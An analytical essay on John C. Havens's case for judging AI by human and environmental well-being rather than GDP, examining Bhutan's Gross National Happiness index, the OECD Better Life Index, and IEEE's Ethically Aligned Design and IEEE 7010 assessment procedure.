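# John C. Havens's case against GDP as the measure of AI's success

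## What Havens argues and where he has argued it

John C. Havens is an American writer on technology and ethics. He argues that companies will build artificial intelligence (AI) to replace people as long as economic growth is the test of its success, and that governments and companies should also judge AI by human and environmental well-being. He first made this case in books, chiefly *Heartificial Intelligence* (2016), and has since made it mostly in talks and interviews.

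Havens is neither an economist nor an engineer, as he admits. He was a professional actor in New York for more than fifteen years, became an executive at the public relations firm Porter Novelli, and wrote about technology for Mashable and the Guardian. In 2015 he began leading an ethics programme at IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional association of about half a million members that also publishes technical standards, including the one for Wi-Fi. Volunteers in that programme wrote *Ethically Aligned Design*, IEEE's guidance on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems. More than 700 experts worked on its three versions between 2016 and 2019, according to Healthcare IT News' *AI development must be guided by ethics, human wellbeing and responsible innovation*. Havens now directs Planet Positive 2030, a sustainability programme at the IEEE Standards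 Association.

Havens often begins by saying that he speaks for himself and not for IEEE. The disclaimer matters because a committee wrote the well-being chapter of *Ethically Aligned Design*. He co-chaired that committee with Laura Musikanski, who runs the Happiness Alliance, a nonprofit that surveys well-being.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a period. It includes a loaf of bread but doesn't count the baker's flour separately, because the price of the loaf already includes it. GDP mostly excludes things without a price. If a father looks after his own child, GDP doesn't change, but if he pays a nursery, it rises by roughly the fee. Statisticians don't subtract anything for a polluted river, and the total doesn't show who received the income. Deciding what to count is partly a matter of judgement. The World Economic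 Forum's *The science of happiness can trump GDP as a guide for policy* (2016) lists homemakers' unpaid work, the drug trade and prostitution among the awkward cases.

People doubted GDP as a measure of national progress long before the current interest in AI. Supporters of the Beyond GDP movement want governments to measure well-being, fairness and the environment, alongside GDP or instead of it. The United Nations now has a high-level expert group on the question, whose work Atiq and Bizikova (2026) follow. Havens's contribution is to connect this criticism to what engineers build.

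### The two books

*Hacking Happiness* (2014) is mainly about personal data. A Kirkus review, quoted on the publisher's page for Havens's *Heartificial Intelligence*, described *Hacking Happiness* as an optimistic account of how wearable devices and augmented reality could make people happier. Havens became interested in happiness through positive psychology, the empirical study of what makes lives go well, after his father, a psychiatrist, died in 2011. He also founded the H(app)athon Project, a nonprofit that used smartphone surveys and was also aimed at making people happier. His interest in national statistics came from Gross National Happiness (GNH), Bhutan's development philosophy and its accompanying survey-based index, which first introduced him to the idea that happiness could mean more than a mood.

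Havens makes the link to automation explicit in the second book, *Heartificial Intelligence* (2016). He treats GDP as a set of values that most countries adopted without much discussion. On his account, those values spread from governments, which measured income and growth, to businesses, which came to judge themselves by profits and shareholder gains, and then to individuals, who learned that consuming was a civic duty and that money would make them happy. He then argues that because machines need no insurance or breaks, it will always be cheaper to use them if they keep improving at human jobs (he stresses that he means cheaper, not better). A company that never questions its focus on growth therefore invites automation, whether or not anyone there has decided on it.

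The book's complaint about GDP also covers AI that watches customers, which Havens blames on the same focus as AI that replaces staff. As long as shareholders expect rising profits, he writes, Google and Facebook will keep secretly tracking people to sell advertising.

Havens quotes Simon Kuznets, the economist who built the first official estimates of American national income in the 1930s, as warning that a nation's welfare can scarcely be inferred from a measure "such as GDP". He took the quotation from a Telegraph article, and its wording is inaccurate. Kuznets did give the warning in 1934, but he wrote of national income "as defined above", and somebody added GDP later.

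### Brussels and Atlanta

On 11 April 2017 IEEE and Knowledge4Innovation (K4I), a Brussels forum, held a dinner debate at the European Parliament. Mady Delvaux, the member who had led the work on the Parliament's report on civil law rules for robots, hosted it. Havens's well-being committee was still recruiting at the time. The Happiness Alliance blog post *the future of happiness* (2017) reports that he had invited its writer to join in February.

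The background paper for the evening, K4I / IEEE's *Prioritizing Wellbeing in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), is unsigned, so it is better evidence of what the group around Havens thought than of his own views. It asks manufacturers how much better society could do if they designed AI with measures of well-being, sustainability and income equality in mind, instead of GDP alone. It proposes research into what manufacturers would gain, a multidisciplinary working group, and standards, including guidance on training AI systems to recognise and prioritise well-being measures. The paper does not specify how a system would do that, or what it should do when the measures conflict.

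A year later, in May 2018, Havens gave the dinner keynote at a conference of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. It is probably the fullest statement of the argument in one place, although he delivered it between jokes and a Monty Python parody, and the steps come out of order. Rearranged, they run like this:

1. People pursue what they measure. Most of his listeners, Havens said, knew roughly how much money they had in the bank. Few could say how much time they had spent with their families.
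2. What governments and companies measure is growth and returns to shareholders.
3. By that measure a company has "no valid business reason to not automate every human job" as fast as it can.
4. The gains will be large, and a minority will get most of them. For the size he cited a 2017 forecast by the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) that AI could raise world GDP in 2030 by up to 14 percent, or $15.7 trillion. For the distribution he cited the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who named inequality as one of the main challenges of worker-replacing technology.
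5. So the measure has to change.

Havens illustrates the third step best. He once interviewed a lawyer who employed ten junior associates at about $50,000 a year each. Software costing about $250,000 would do their work 70 percent more productively and with 85 percent fewer errors. The lawyer asked him what to do, and Havens had no answer. He also repeated a calculation he had recently come across, which suggested that a machine need only be 34 percent as good as a person to be worth buying, once the buyer accounts for tax and depreciation. He added that he was no accountant and hoped the numbers were right.

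This is a fairly persuasive account of incentives, though "every human job" is an overstatement. A firm has a business reason to keep people wherever the machine does the work badly or customers will pay extra for a human.

An economist might doubt the second step more as an explanation than as a description, because GDP is a national statistic and no company reports it to shareholders.

Havens connects governments' use of GDP to firms' decisions through his book's account of values spreading from governments to firms, but he offers no evidence for that account beyond its plausibility. Whether a government that dropped GDP would change any firm's decision to automate is a question for economists.

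The argument also has a gap between its fourth and fifth steps. If the problem is that a few people will collect the $15.7 trillion, a government could tax them and share out the money without changing the statistics it uses. Havens knows the proposals for a universal basic income and has some sympathy with them. In Atlanta he complained that people who promise "more meaningful jobs" never say who will pay people's bills or fund their retraining in the meantime.

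### "GDP plus"

Havens told the Atlanta audience that he was not against GDP but meant "GDP plus". He promised to explain the phrase but never quite did. He went on to describe the triple bottom line, the idea that a company should account for its effects on people and the planet as well as its profit. He said growth figures do not register Cape Town's water shortage or the spread of depression.

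His most concrete example came out of his work with Delvaux. At the end of the quarter, a chief executive tells her shareholders that she has met her financial, environmental and societal targets. If she misses the environmental or societal ones, she loses her job, which separates this arrangement from ordinary corporate responsibility. In the podcast interview *Metrics for wellbeing with John C. Havens* (Byford and Havens, 2019), he complained that companies which claim a triple bottom line still maximise shareholder growth every quarter and then try to do something nice for the climate.

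The business example Havens gave in Atlanta is less helpful, because profit and well-being did not conflict in it. In the example, which came from the Harvard management scholar Michael Porter, a company improved the squalid living conditions of coffee growers in Costa Rica and did better business as a result. A chief executive needs "GDP plus" for cases where the two do conflict, and Havens has given different answers about how to weigh them. In Atlanta he wanted well-being to count along with money. On the podcast he first said that the three bottom lines had to be equal, and later urged policymakers to put climate and mental health "over and above fiscal things".

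Havens suggested that self-driving cars would free parking lots for trees. Ben Byford, the podcast's host, replied that developers would more likely build housing or shops there. Havens answered that planners who gave people and the planet equal weight might keep the green space or build homes that generate their own power, and that without such measures short-term growth would take priority by default. His answer is reasonable, but it makes the outcome depend more on planning rules than on the car's design.

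Two ways Havens often puts his case can mislead. He says he opposes "exponential" profit and growth, not profit as such, but any steady percentage growth is exponential, even 1 percent a year. He seems to mean growth without limit. He also compares GDP to the sales of a record shop where he worked at sixteen, which took in $2,000 and had perhaps $600 left after wages and rent. The comparison is only partly right. GDP already excludes what firms buy from one another as inputs, and wages belong in it because they are somebody's income, but it does not subtract wear on buildings and machines or damage to nature. His other example, the oil spill that raises GDP through the clean-up work, illustrates the point better.

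In an interview with Healthcare IT News, in 2021 or later, Havens applied the argument to individual products. He said that unless designers specify something else, four tests apply: the product should make a profit, cause no physical harm, give customers value and, if possible, spare the environment. Companies track profit through quarterly figures and customer value largely through sales. Mental health has no uniform standard at the design stage, and environmental effects tend to come up only after production has begun. Havens wanted designers to put people and planet first and then work out what profit was possible, which is a stronger demand than "GDP plus".

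His recent statements keep to that order. According to Wadsworth in *Faith, AI, and the Planet*, he now asks first how people can help the planet and everything living on it to flourish, and only then which tool, AI or otherwise, would serve. In *Faith, Love, and AI with John Havens*, a podcast from about 2025, he told Vaidyanathan that caregiving was the main thing missing from GDP. He also called all use of generative AI irresponsible, though he admitted to using ChatGPT occasionally. This differs sharply from his 2016 book, where he insisted that he was not anti-AI. His reasons were mostly about data taken without permission and the lack of disclosure to users, and the judgement does not depend on his case against GDP.

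### Tracking one's own values

The personal half of Havens's case starts from a question he has repeated for a decade: how will machines know what we value if we don't know ourselves? Companies already infer people's values from what they click on and buy. In an interview with Beard (2015), *Author and Hieroglyph Community Member John C. Havens*, he objected that companies using this method record outward behaviour but never ask people what they think or feel. If people can't say what they value, designers will rely on that record or on their own assumptions.

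His remedy is a survey. Participants rate twelve values, such as family, nature and spirituality, from 1 to 10 for importance. Every evening for three weeks, they rate how far they lived by each value that day. The organisers then average the 21 daily scores for each value and compare the average with the opening rating. In Havens's example, someone gives nature a 9 at the start and averages 3, and the six-point gap prompts the person to ask whether their life has drifted from what they care about.

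The survey draws on a claim from positive psychology that well-being falls when people do not live by their values. As Havens describes it, the survey cannot test that claim because it has no separate measure of well-being to compare with the gaps. He acknowledged to the Atlanta audience that the exercise was more a daily reflection than empirical work. He has given different accounts of where the twelve values come from. He told Beard that he and a friend with a doctorate in positive psychology had drawn them from earlier studies, but in Atlanta he credited them to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz's best-known list has ten basic values, including achievement, security and benevolence, but not family or nature.

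Havens uses the term Values by Design for the step from self-knowledge to machines. People would record their values in a form that software can read, and devices would act on them. A self-driving car might read its passenger's values as he walked towards it and adjust its behaviour within local law. In one of Havens's examples, an Orthodox Jewish family's car could use the fast lane to get home before the Sabbath. The example is awkward because the other drivers have values too, and the family gains partly by disadvantaging them.

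A reader's review on the blog Manuscrypts, *Heartificial Intelligence* (2018), makes the related objection that people differ even in their basic outlook on values, and nobody can codify what they cannot agree on. This objection has little force against the survey, because each person answers it only about their own life. It is a good deal stronger against any national measure meant to stand beside GDP, because somebody must choose a single list of values for everyone.

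### Whom he draws on

Havens leans on several well-known critics of GDP, usually from memory and in front of an audience, and some of the details need correcting.

Havens says he is a huge fan of Joseph Stiglitz, who chaired a commission on measuring economic performance and social progress for the French government. Havens told the Atlanta audience that, according to the commission's 2009 report, well-being is easier to measure than productivity. None of the report's twelve recommendations makes that comparison. The commission urged statisticians to shift their emphasis from measuring production to measuring well-being, and said they could collect meaningful data on it. That supports Havens's conclusion but doesn't imply that measuring well-being would be easy.

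Havens cites Marilyn Waring, the New Zealand politician and scholar who wrote *If Women Counted* (1988), on unpaid care, and traces its omission from GDP to the Bretton Woods conference of 1944. He is right about the omission but wrong about the conference, which founded the International Monetary Fund and what became the World Bank. The accounting rules that Waring attacks are the United Nations' system, first published in 1953. Havens takes the proposal to count care whoever does it from Riane Eisler, who writes on what she calls caring economics, and he mentions his own two years at home with his son. He also likes the Genuine Progress Indicator, an alternative to GDP that puts a money value on work in the home. On the 2019 podcast he made an oddly commercial argument for it, that a parent who raises a child for eighteen years has created a new consumer, and so a revenue stream for the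 country.

Counting care in GDP is a different reform from reporting well-being alongside it. Carnegie Council's *Sustainable, Happy, Efficient* (2013) distinguishes indicators that would replace GDP from those that would revise or supplement it. Havens wants to both revise and supplement GDP, but he doesn't separate the two. As supplements, he points to GNH and the Better Life Index, an online tool from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that lets users weight its topics. In the Atlanta talk, he warmly recommends Kate Raworth's *Doughnut Economics* (2017), which sets a social floor and an ecological ceiling for the economy, but he says little more about it.

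Havens returns most often to the speech Robert Kennedy gave at the University of Kansas in March 1968. Kennedy spoke of gross national product (GNP), then the standard American figure, which measures the output of a country's residents and their property wherever it takes place. The difference between GNP and GDP matters little for Havens's argument. Havens correctly reports Kennedy's complaint that GNP includes cigarette advertising, but Kennedy did not mention the wrecked oil tanker that Havens attributes to the speech. Havens also says Kennedy gave the speech about a year before his death, when it was less than three months before.

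Havens also told the Atlanta audience that the speech inspired Bhutan to adopt Gross National Happiness (GNH). When he later spoke to Vaidyanathan, he said only that it had "apparently" done so. Bhutanese accounts credit the country's own king. At a 2019 event where Havens also spoke, recorded in Harvard Divinity School's *Gross National Happiness Conference Panel Two*, the former government planner Namgyal Lhendup said the king had ranked GNH above GNP. The phrase dates from the 1970s, after the speech, so the speech could have influenced it, but Havens offers no evidence that it did.

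## How Gross National Happiness and the Better Life Index are calculated

GNH was a principle of government for more than thirty years before anyone calculated it. Ura, Alkire and Zangmo (2012), in *GNH and GNH Index*, write that Bhutan's king ranked GNH above GNP in 1972. They trace the idea to the country's legal code of 1729, under which a government that could not create happiness for its people had no reason to exist. The Centre for Bhutan Studies ran a trial survey in 2006, produced a first index in 2008 and replaced it with the present version in 2010.

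### From answers to a score

Interviewers visit a sample of residents aged 15 and over and ask about nine areas of life, which the Centre calls domains. Each domain counts for a ninth of the index, and the nine contain 33 indicators between them. For every indicator the researchers set a sufficiency cutoff, the level they regard as enough. Ura, Alkire and colleagues (2023), in *GNH 2022*, list cutoffs such as these:

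| Domain | One of its indicators, with the cutoff | Weight in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological well-being | Life satisfaction of at least 19 on a scale from 5 to 25 | 3.7% |
| Health | At least 26 healthy days in the past month | 3.3% |
| Time use | At least eight hours' sleep | 5.6% |
| Education | Six years of schooling | 3.3% |
| Cultural diversity and resilience | Six days at social or cultural events in the past year | 3.3% |
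| Good governance | Plans to vote, and went to at least one local meeting in the past year | 4.4% |
| Community vitality | Gave away 10% of household income and volunteered on three days in the past year | 3.3% |
| Ecological diversity and resilience | No crop damage or abandoned land because of wildlife (rural residents only) | 4.4% |
| Living standards | Household income of about 33,000 ngultrum a year per person | 3.7% |

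Some of these indicators would look odd in a Western happiness survey. For example, a contented person who gives away 5 percent of the household's income still falls below the threshold for donations. The designers intend this, because they define happiness to include concern for other people.

The researchers mark each person as sufficient or not on every indicator. Going past a cutoff earns nothing extra, so thirty years of study count the same as six. They then add up the weights of the indicators on which the person is sufficient. Anyone who reaches 66 percent, roughly six domains out of nine, counts as happy, and everyone else counts as "not yet happy". The index is

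GNH = 1 − (H × A)

where H is the share of people who are not yet happy and A is the average share of the domains in which those people fall short. For 2010, Ura, Alkire and colleagues (2012), in *An Extensive Analysis of GNH Index*, put H at 59.1 percent and A at 43.4 percent, so the index was 1 − (0.591 × 0.434), or about 0.743.

Equivalently, the index counts the 40.9 percent of people who are happy in full and the other 59.1 percent at 56.6 percent each, the average share of the domains in which they have enough. A slightly awkward consequence is that a person who rises from 65 to 66 percent starts to count in full and adds 0.35 to the total, while a much worse-off person who rises from 30 to 40 percent adds only 0.10. The index does give the government a reason to help people who are not yet happy, as its designers say, but a government that wanted a better score quickly would start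 with those just below the 66 percent threshold.

The index rose to 0.756 in 2015 and 0.781 in 2022. The 2022 survey, the most recent, covered 11,052 people, 48.1 percent of whom counted as happy. Ura and colleagues found considerable gains since 2015 in positive emotions, schooling, literacy, housing, household assets and income. Housing, assets and income also tend to improve as an economy grows, so GNH and GDP overlap more than their names suggest.

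### Screening policies in advance

The index describes how people are doing after policies have taken effect. Bhutan also developed a screening tool for judging proposals before adopting them, which is closer to what Havens wants for AI. Penjore writes in *GNH Screening Tool* that the government would approve only the policies and projects that passed. The full framework, the Centre for Bhutan Studies' *GNH Screening Tool*, has 23 criteria drawn from the nine domains, including pollution, stress, family and equity.

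A later presentation by the Gross National Happiness Commission, the government's planning body, used 26 criteria. A diverse group of at least 10 to 15 people scored the proposal on each one. A score of 1 meant harm, 2 meant an unknown effect, 3 meant no appreciable effect and 4 meant improvement. A proposal with no appreciable effect on any criterion would score 78 out of 104, and a policy had to score higher than that to pass. The scale is cautious because harm lowers the total by two points from neutral and an unknown effect lowers it by one, while an improvement raises it by only one.

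Still, a policy can pass on its total score despite low scores on individual criteria. Bhutan's renewable energy policy passed with 86.46 from the economic affairs ministry and 83.40 from the Gross National Happiness Commission, although both groups scored it below neutral on equity, corruption, gender equality, equality before the courts and stress. However, evaluators were asked on the form to propose mitigating measures for any criterion they scored 1 or 2.

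### The Better Life Index

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, launched the Better Life Index in 2011. The index uses existing national statistics and surveys, and it leaves the most contentious choice to the user. OECD's *What's the Better Life Index?*, the guide to the older version, lists eleven topics: housing, income, jobs, community, education, environment, governance, health, life satisfaction, safety and work-life balance. In 2025 the OECD updated the tool and renamed some of the topics. It relaunched the index that November as part of its Well-being Data Monitor, which also has three dashboards covering more than 80 indicators (OECD, 2025).

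The current version uses 24 indicators in units as different as dollars and years. To combine them, the OECD converts each one to a scale from 0 to 1:

(country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

If employment rates ranged from 50 to 90 percent, for instance, a country at 80 percent would score 0.75. For harmful outcomes such as homicide, the OECD subtracts the score from 1. It then averages the indicators within each topic with equal weight.

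Users of the Better Life Index rate each of its 11 topics from 0 to 10, starting from a default of 5. A topic's weight is its rating divided by the sum of all the ratings. If a user rates knowledge and skills 10 and leaves the other ten topics at 5, knowledge and skills gets a weight of 10/60, or 16.7 percent, and each of the others gets 8.3 percent.

An invented example with two topics shows how much the weights matter. Country A scores 0.9 on income and 0.4 on work-life balance, while Country B scores 0.6 and 0.8. At equal weights, B leads by 0.70 to 0.65. If income counts three times as much as work-life balance, A leads by 0.775 to 0.65. A moves ahead once income counts over a third more than work-life balance, and many reasonable people would disagree by that much. A user can also rate income at 10 and everything else at 0, which produces a ranking by income alone.

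The Better Life Index has two limits as a complement to GDP. The OECD warns that different versions are not comparable, so the index cannot show whether a country is doing better than it was ten years ago, which is most of what people use GDP for. The index also relies on national averages. *Towards a distribution-sensitive Better Life Index*, a paper published by the OECD, points out that it therefore misses how well-being is spread within a country. GNH captures this better because its researchers add up each person's answers before combining results across people. They can tell a country where the same people are poor, ill and overworked from one where different people have each problem.

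### Are the numbers arbitrary?

The weights are to some extent arbitrary, and the designers of GNH admit it. Ura and colleagues drew on discussions with national leaders, village focus groups and statistics, and concluded that "the final choice of weights is arbitrary" and that readers should think of each weight as a range. They also built thirteen trial versions of the index, with between 15 and 173 indicators, before settling on 33.

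The happiness threshold makes the biggest difference to the headline. The Centre publishes results for two other thresholds besides 66 percent, and its group averages for 2010 are enough to recalculate the index at each:

| Share of domains needed to count as happy | Happy in 2010 | GNH Index in 2010 | Happy in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89.6% | 0.94 | 93.6% |
| 66% (official) | 40.9% | 0.74 | 48.1% |
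| 77% | 8.3% | 0.65 | 9.5% |

Depending on the threshold, the same interviews can show that almost everyone in a country is happy or that hardly anyone is. Asia News Network (2023) reported that 93.6 percent of Bhutanese said they felt happy, but that figure is the share who met the 50 percent threshold and does not come from asking people whether they feel happy. Nearly half of those people are "not yet happy" by the official rule. The designers rejected the lower threshold partly because it would have limited the government's attention to the unhappiest tenth of the population. That is a sensible reason for choosing a policy target, but it has little to do with the point at which a person becomes happy.

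The best reply to the charge is that the share of happy people rose between 2010 and 2022 whichever threshold is used, as the table also shows. The size of that share depends on a chosen threshold, but the direction of change is reasonably reliable as long as the rules stay the same between surveys.

Changing the weights affects the results more. Ura and colleagues sorted Bhutan's 20 districts into four bands by their 2010 scores, then divided the domains into three groups of three and gave each group in turn half the total weight. When psychological well-being, culture and community got the extra weight, Thimphu dropped from the top band to the bottom, and the eastern district of Tashigang rose from the bottom band to the second. However, 17 of the 20 districts scored between 0.7 and 0.8 and the samples were small, so their exact order was not very meaningful to begin with.

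Changing the weights also changes which problem appears most urgent, and this effect is harder to excuse. Under the official weights, long working hours were the largest source of shortfall among people who were not yet happy. The largest source was lack of schooling when living standards, health and education received half the weight, and low attendance at social and cultural events when psychological well-being, culture and community received half.

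The designers nevertheless call the index robust, but part of their evidence doesn't support them. They tested statistically whether the different weightings gave different results. The test found no significant difference for the districts but a significant one for the indicators. They took both results as signs of robustness, though opposite results from the same test can't both be. Their better evidence is that the indicator difference was small and that follow-up tests on pairs of weightings found nothing significant.

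They also defend the cutoffs by arguing that every cutoff involves a judgement, and that poverty lines are arbitrary too but governments find them useful. In an article for the Bhutanese newspaper Kuensel, Ura says the Centre based its thresholds on international norms, national standards and consultation. The Centre also set the happiness threshold well below 100 percent so that an atheist who doesn't pray, or an old person who never went to school, could still count as happy.

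The OECD avoids much of this argument by not publishing an official ranking, and it says its default weights do not represent its view of what matters. But users can change only the weights of the topics. The OECD chose the topics and the indicators, and within the topic of work and job quality it gives the gender wage gap the same weight as the employment rate.

GDP also uses weights, which are market prices. No committee chose them, which is an advantage over GNH, but they give more influence to people with more money to spend. Someone who objects to GNH because it involves value judgements should probably object to GDP for the same reason, though the judgements in GDP are harder for any one government to adjust in its own favour.

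Havens proposes that a chief executive should lose her job for missing social or environmental targets. If the target were a composite index, she would have a strong incentive to lobby over its weights. IEEE's guidance avoids this problem by not choosing a single indicator.

### Bhutan's own record

Around 1990, almost two decades after the king made GNH his stated aim, Bhutan drove out a large part of its Nepali-speaking minority, the Lhotshampa of the south. The government had tightened its citizenship law in 1985. In 1989 it began enforcing the dress and etiquette of the Buddhist north, and around the same time removed Nepali from schools. Protests and a crackdown followed, and roughly 100,000 people ended up in refugee camps in Nepal. The government maintained that many of them were illegal immigrants or had left voluntarily. Most have since resettled abroad, mainly in the United States.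 The dispute continues. Bhutan News Network's *Rights Groups Urge Nepal and Bhutan to Address Refugee Crisis* (2026) reports that two groups asked the countries to resume talks and called on Bhutan to free its remaining political prisoners.

Exiles and human rights campaigners have long argued that GNH gives Bhutan an undeservedly flattering image. The index's method lends them some support, because it covers only people living in Bhutan and the surveys began long after the refugees had left. Even if there had been a survey in 1990, expelling unhappy people would have raised the next score.

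Driglam Namzha, the etiquette that the government enforced in 1989, is also one of the 33 indicators. To count as sufficient in it, a person must call it important and believe that its practice is getting stronger. It makes up 2.2 percent of the index, twice as much as the indicator for fundamental rights, which includes freedom from discrimination. The designers gave rights a low weight because answers about them are subjective and hard to compare over time. That reasoning seems to apply at least as much to opinions about etiquette.

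The survey also misses people who emigrate. Since the pandemic, tens of thousands of Bhutanese, many of them young and educated, have left to work or study abroad, most often in Australia. None of the 33 indicators records whether a person has a job, although unemployment will show up indirectly in income and in satisfaction with one's occupation. The work indicator measures only whether people work more than eight hours a day, so somebody with no job can easily pass it. The index could therefore reach its highest value in 2022 while many young people were deciding that their prospects were better elsewhere.

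Tshering Tobgay, who is again Bhutan's prime minister, argued when he first took office in 2013 that talk of GNH had distracted the country from debt, unemployment and corruption. Ura and colleagues write that the concept note for the government's thirteenth five-year plan deliberately turns towards the economy and aims to make Bhutan a high-income country within ten years. On the place of GNH in such a plan, they argue that the government should put people's quality of life at the centre of the recovery.

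## How Ethically Aligned Design and IEEE 7010 apply well-being measures to AI

GNH and the Better Life Index describe whole countries. *Ethically Aligned Design*, written by volunteers, turns the same complaint about GDP into instructions for people building a single product. The first edition (2019), whose framework is IEEE's *From Principles to Practice*, has eight general principles. The second principle requires makers of autonomous and intelligent systems to adopt increased human well-being as "a primary success criterion for development".

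The words "a primary" leave room for other criteria, and IEEE's texts differ on how much. The introduction to the principles puts benefits to people and nature above commercial considerations. According to the well-being chapter, harm can result when social and environmental factors get less than equal priority with financial ones. In slides on the later procedure, IEEE Standards Association (2022) presented well-being indicators as a complement to financial and growth metrics. Havens has moved between these three positions in his talks.

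### What makers measure now

Havens and Musikanski's committee wrote the well-being chapter for engineers who had never come across research on the subject. According to the chapter, these engineers largely judge success by profit, GDP, consumption levels and occupational safety. A system can therefore be legal, profitable and safe and still damage people's mental health or their control over their own lives.

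The list is a little odd, because a product team is more likely to watch accuracy, sales and active users than GDP. The committee cites no study of what teams watch. Correcting the list would not hurt the argument much, because a product can have very active users whose well-being is poor, such as a lonely person who can't stop talking to a chatbot.

The committee concedes that companies will remain under pressure to deliver financial results as long as the wider economy puts those first, but it says well-being measures can also bring savings, trust and a better reputation. As with Havens's coffee growers, though, a company doesn't need a new principle to do what is already profitable.

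### Two ways into a product

IEEE's committee sorts the available well-being measures into four kinds. Subjective indicators come from surveys, such as the European Social Survey. Objective indicators cover conditions such as income, crime and housing. Composite indices combine several measures, as the United Nations' Human Development Index does. Social media data consists of public posts, from which software estimates the mood of a region or group. A product's maker can put survey questions to a few hundred users fairly easily, but social media data would be of little use if the product is aimed at people who rarely post.

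Makers can use these measures in two ways. One is to find out how a product affects people and then change it. The committee's best example is a team that offered smart wheelchairs to people who already used ordinary ones. Some were delighted by the chance to get about more easily, but others expected to have less contact with people and feel more isolated, presumably because nobody would need to push them. A test of speed or safety would not have revealed this concern. The committee reports no measurement of whether these expectations came true.

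The committee concludes that a maker should not adopt a change just because it improves one indicator or suits one group, but it does not say how the maker should decide. A wheelchair maker could let each person choose, but that is harder with software that sets staffing levels for a whole care home.

The other way is to give the system itself a well-being goal. The background paper for the 2017 Brussels debate had left open how a machine could prioritise well-being, and the chapter gets somewhat further. It suggests adding well-being measures as auxiliary objectives, which engineers would weight and combine with the system's main task. Its example is teaching software that aims for students' social and emotional development as well as their learning. In the simplest version, the software would choose the lesson plan with the highest

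score = (1 − w) × learning + w × well-being

where w is the weight on well-being. Suppose Plan A scores 0.9 for learning and 0.5 for well-being, while Plan B scores 0.8 and 0.7. The software picks A if w is below a third and B if it is above. The committee rightly says that engineers have established methods for combining goals, but somebody still has to choose the trade-off, and the chapter doesn't suggest one.

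This second way is also riskier, because a system can raise a well-being score without helping anyone. For example, teaching software designed to keep students cheerful could set easier work. The chapter warns about products that use psychological data to manipulate people but doesn't connect that warning to its own proposal.

It also recommends learning from Pepper, a humanoid robot that uploads data about its interactions so that every unit can copy an action that worked for one. The committee would require the consent of the robots' owners. In a care home, the owner would probably be the company that runs the home, but the robot would be recording the residents. Elsewhere, the committee asks for consent and strict rules whenever makers collect well-being data, and those protections ought to cover residents too.

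### IEEE 7010, activity by activity

The IEEE Standards Association followed with a full procedure, the *IEEE Recommended Practice for Assessing the Impact of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2020), which is usually called IEEE 7010 and is free to download. Musikanski chaired the working group. The paper *IEEE 7010* (Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues, 2020) presents the procedure. Its four authors, with Havens listed last, all belonged to the working group, so the paper is a good guide to the procedure but hardly an independent judgement of it. They write that the opinions are their own and not IEEE's.

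IEEE 7010 is a recommended practice, ranking between a guide and a full standard. A guide describes what an organisation can do, a recommended practice what it should do, and a full standard what it must do to comply. Schiff and colleagues say IEEE 7010 was given the middle rank because people still knew little about measuring AI's effects on well-being.

The well-being chapter has a hypothetical product that suits the procedure, a companion robot for older people in assisted living. In the committee's story, a company rushes the robot to market without learning what residents need, and it may leave them lonelier. A company that followed IEEE 7010 would go through five activities (the details about the robot are invented here):

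1. The company analyses the product and talks to the people it affects. It asks what the system is, what need it meets, who will use it (including people it was not meant for), who else it might affect, and which good and bad effects are likely. Then it interviews residents, relatives and care staff. It might learn that a carer's morning visit is a resident's only conversation of the day, and that the home wants the robot so that it can shorten those visits.
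2. It chooses indicators and sets them out in a dashboard, a set of measures shown side by side. IEEE 7010 offers samples in twelve domains: affect (people's feelings), community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government, psychological well-being, satisfaction with life, and work. For each indicator the company records its source, its domain, the reason for choosing it and any changes to the wording.
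3. It plans and collects data. Before the robots arrive, it measures the residents who will get one and a statistically similar group who won't. It measures both groups again afterwards, perhaps at three months and at a year.
4. It compares the results and uses them to improve the robot.
5. It repeats the process, refining the indicators as it learns, and can publish what it finds.

The breadth of the second activity is probably the best thing about IEEE 7010. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) contrasts it with tools that deal mainly with biased or opaque algorithms, and gives the example of a developer who discovers through an assessment that a system may increase air pollution. The robot's dashboard might look like this:

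| Domain | What the company measures | A result that should count against the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological well-being | Residents' answers to a loneliness questionnaire | They become lonelier than similar residents without a robot |
| Community | Hours a week that residents spend with other people | Relatives or carers visit less |
| Satisfaction with life | Residents' rating of their lives from 0 to 10 | Ratings fall compared with the other group |
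| Health | Falls and nights of poor sleep | Falls become more common |
| Work | Carers' hours and job satisfaction | The home cuts jobs, or carers spend their shifts fixing robots |

The comparison group matters a good deal. Suppose that over a winter, average loneliness on a ten-point scale rises from 5.0 to 5.4 among residents with robots and from 5.0 to 5.8 among those without. Looking only at its own users, the company would conclude that the robot had made them lonelier. The better estimate is

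effect = (change with the robot) − (change without it) = 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4

so the robot seems to have helped. The estimate assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. It would mislead if, for example, families bought robots mainly when they were about to visit less. A company could largely avoid this by drawing lots to decide which homes get the robots first.

Schiff and colleagues accept that it is difficult to link changes in well-being to a particular product, but argue that companies should improve the assessments rather than abandon them. They note that the data may include facial expressions and physiological readings, which are highly sensitive. IEEE 7010 refers companies to privacy law such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, but is not a data protection standard.

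### Could a product fail?

A critic could fairly call this guidance vague, because the committee writes that it does not "advocate for any specific indicator or methodology", and IEEE 7010 gives examples but lets each organisation choose.

The committee reasonably answers that the people a system affects should help choose the measures, because well-being means different things in rich and poor countries and to different groups within them. Engineers often misunderstand people whose education and background differ from their own. Some of what matters is also hard to put into numbers, and a company may learn of it only by talking to the people affected. The committee warns that participants with more status may dominate these talks, and that organisers may exclude activists for already having a view or rule out awkward subjects such as the cost of health insurance.

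In a companion document, IEEE points readers to existing well-being scales and to ready-made survey questions from the OECD and others. Companies can use these to measure loneliness or life satisfaction properly.

Defining failure is harder. The chapter partly addresses this by saying that makers should be ready to modify or even "roll back" technology that reduces well-being as the affected people define it. But it sets no threshold or deadline, and it appoints no outsider to judge. The procedure Schiff and colleagues describe has no equivalent to the third column of the robot's table. They say that IEEE 7010 does not specify everything a company should do with bad results, because that depends on the product and the circumstances. A company would fail to follow the procedure if it skipped the interviews, for instance, but it could complete every activity, find that residents are lonelier,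 and keep selling the robot.

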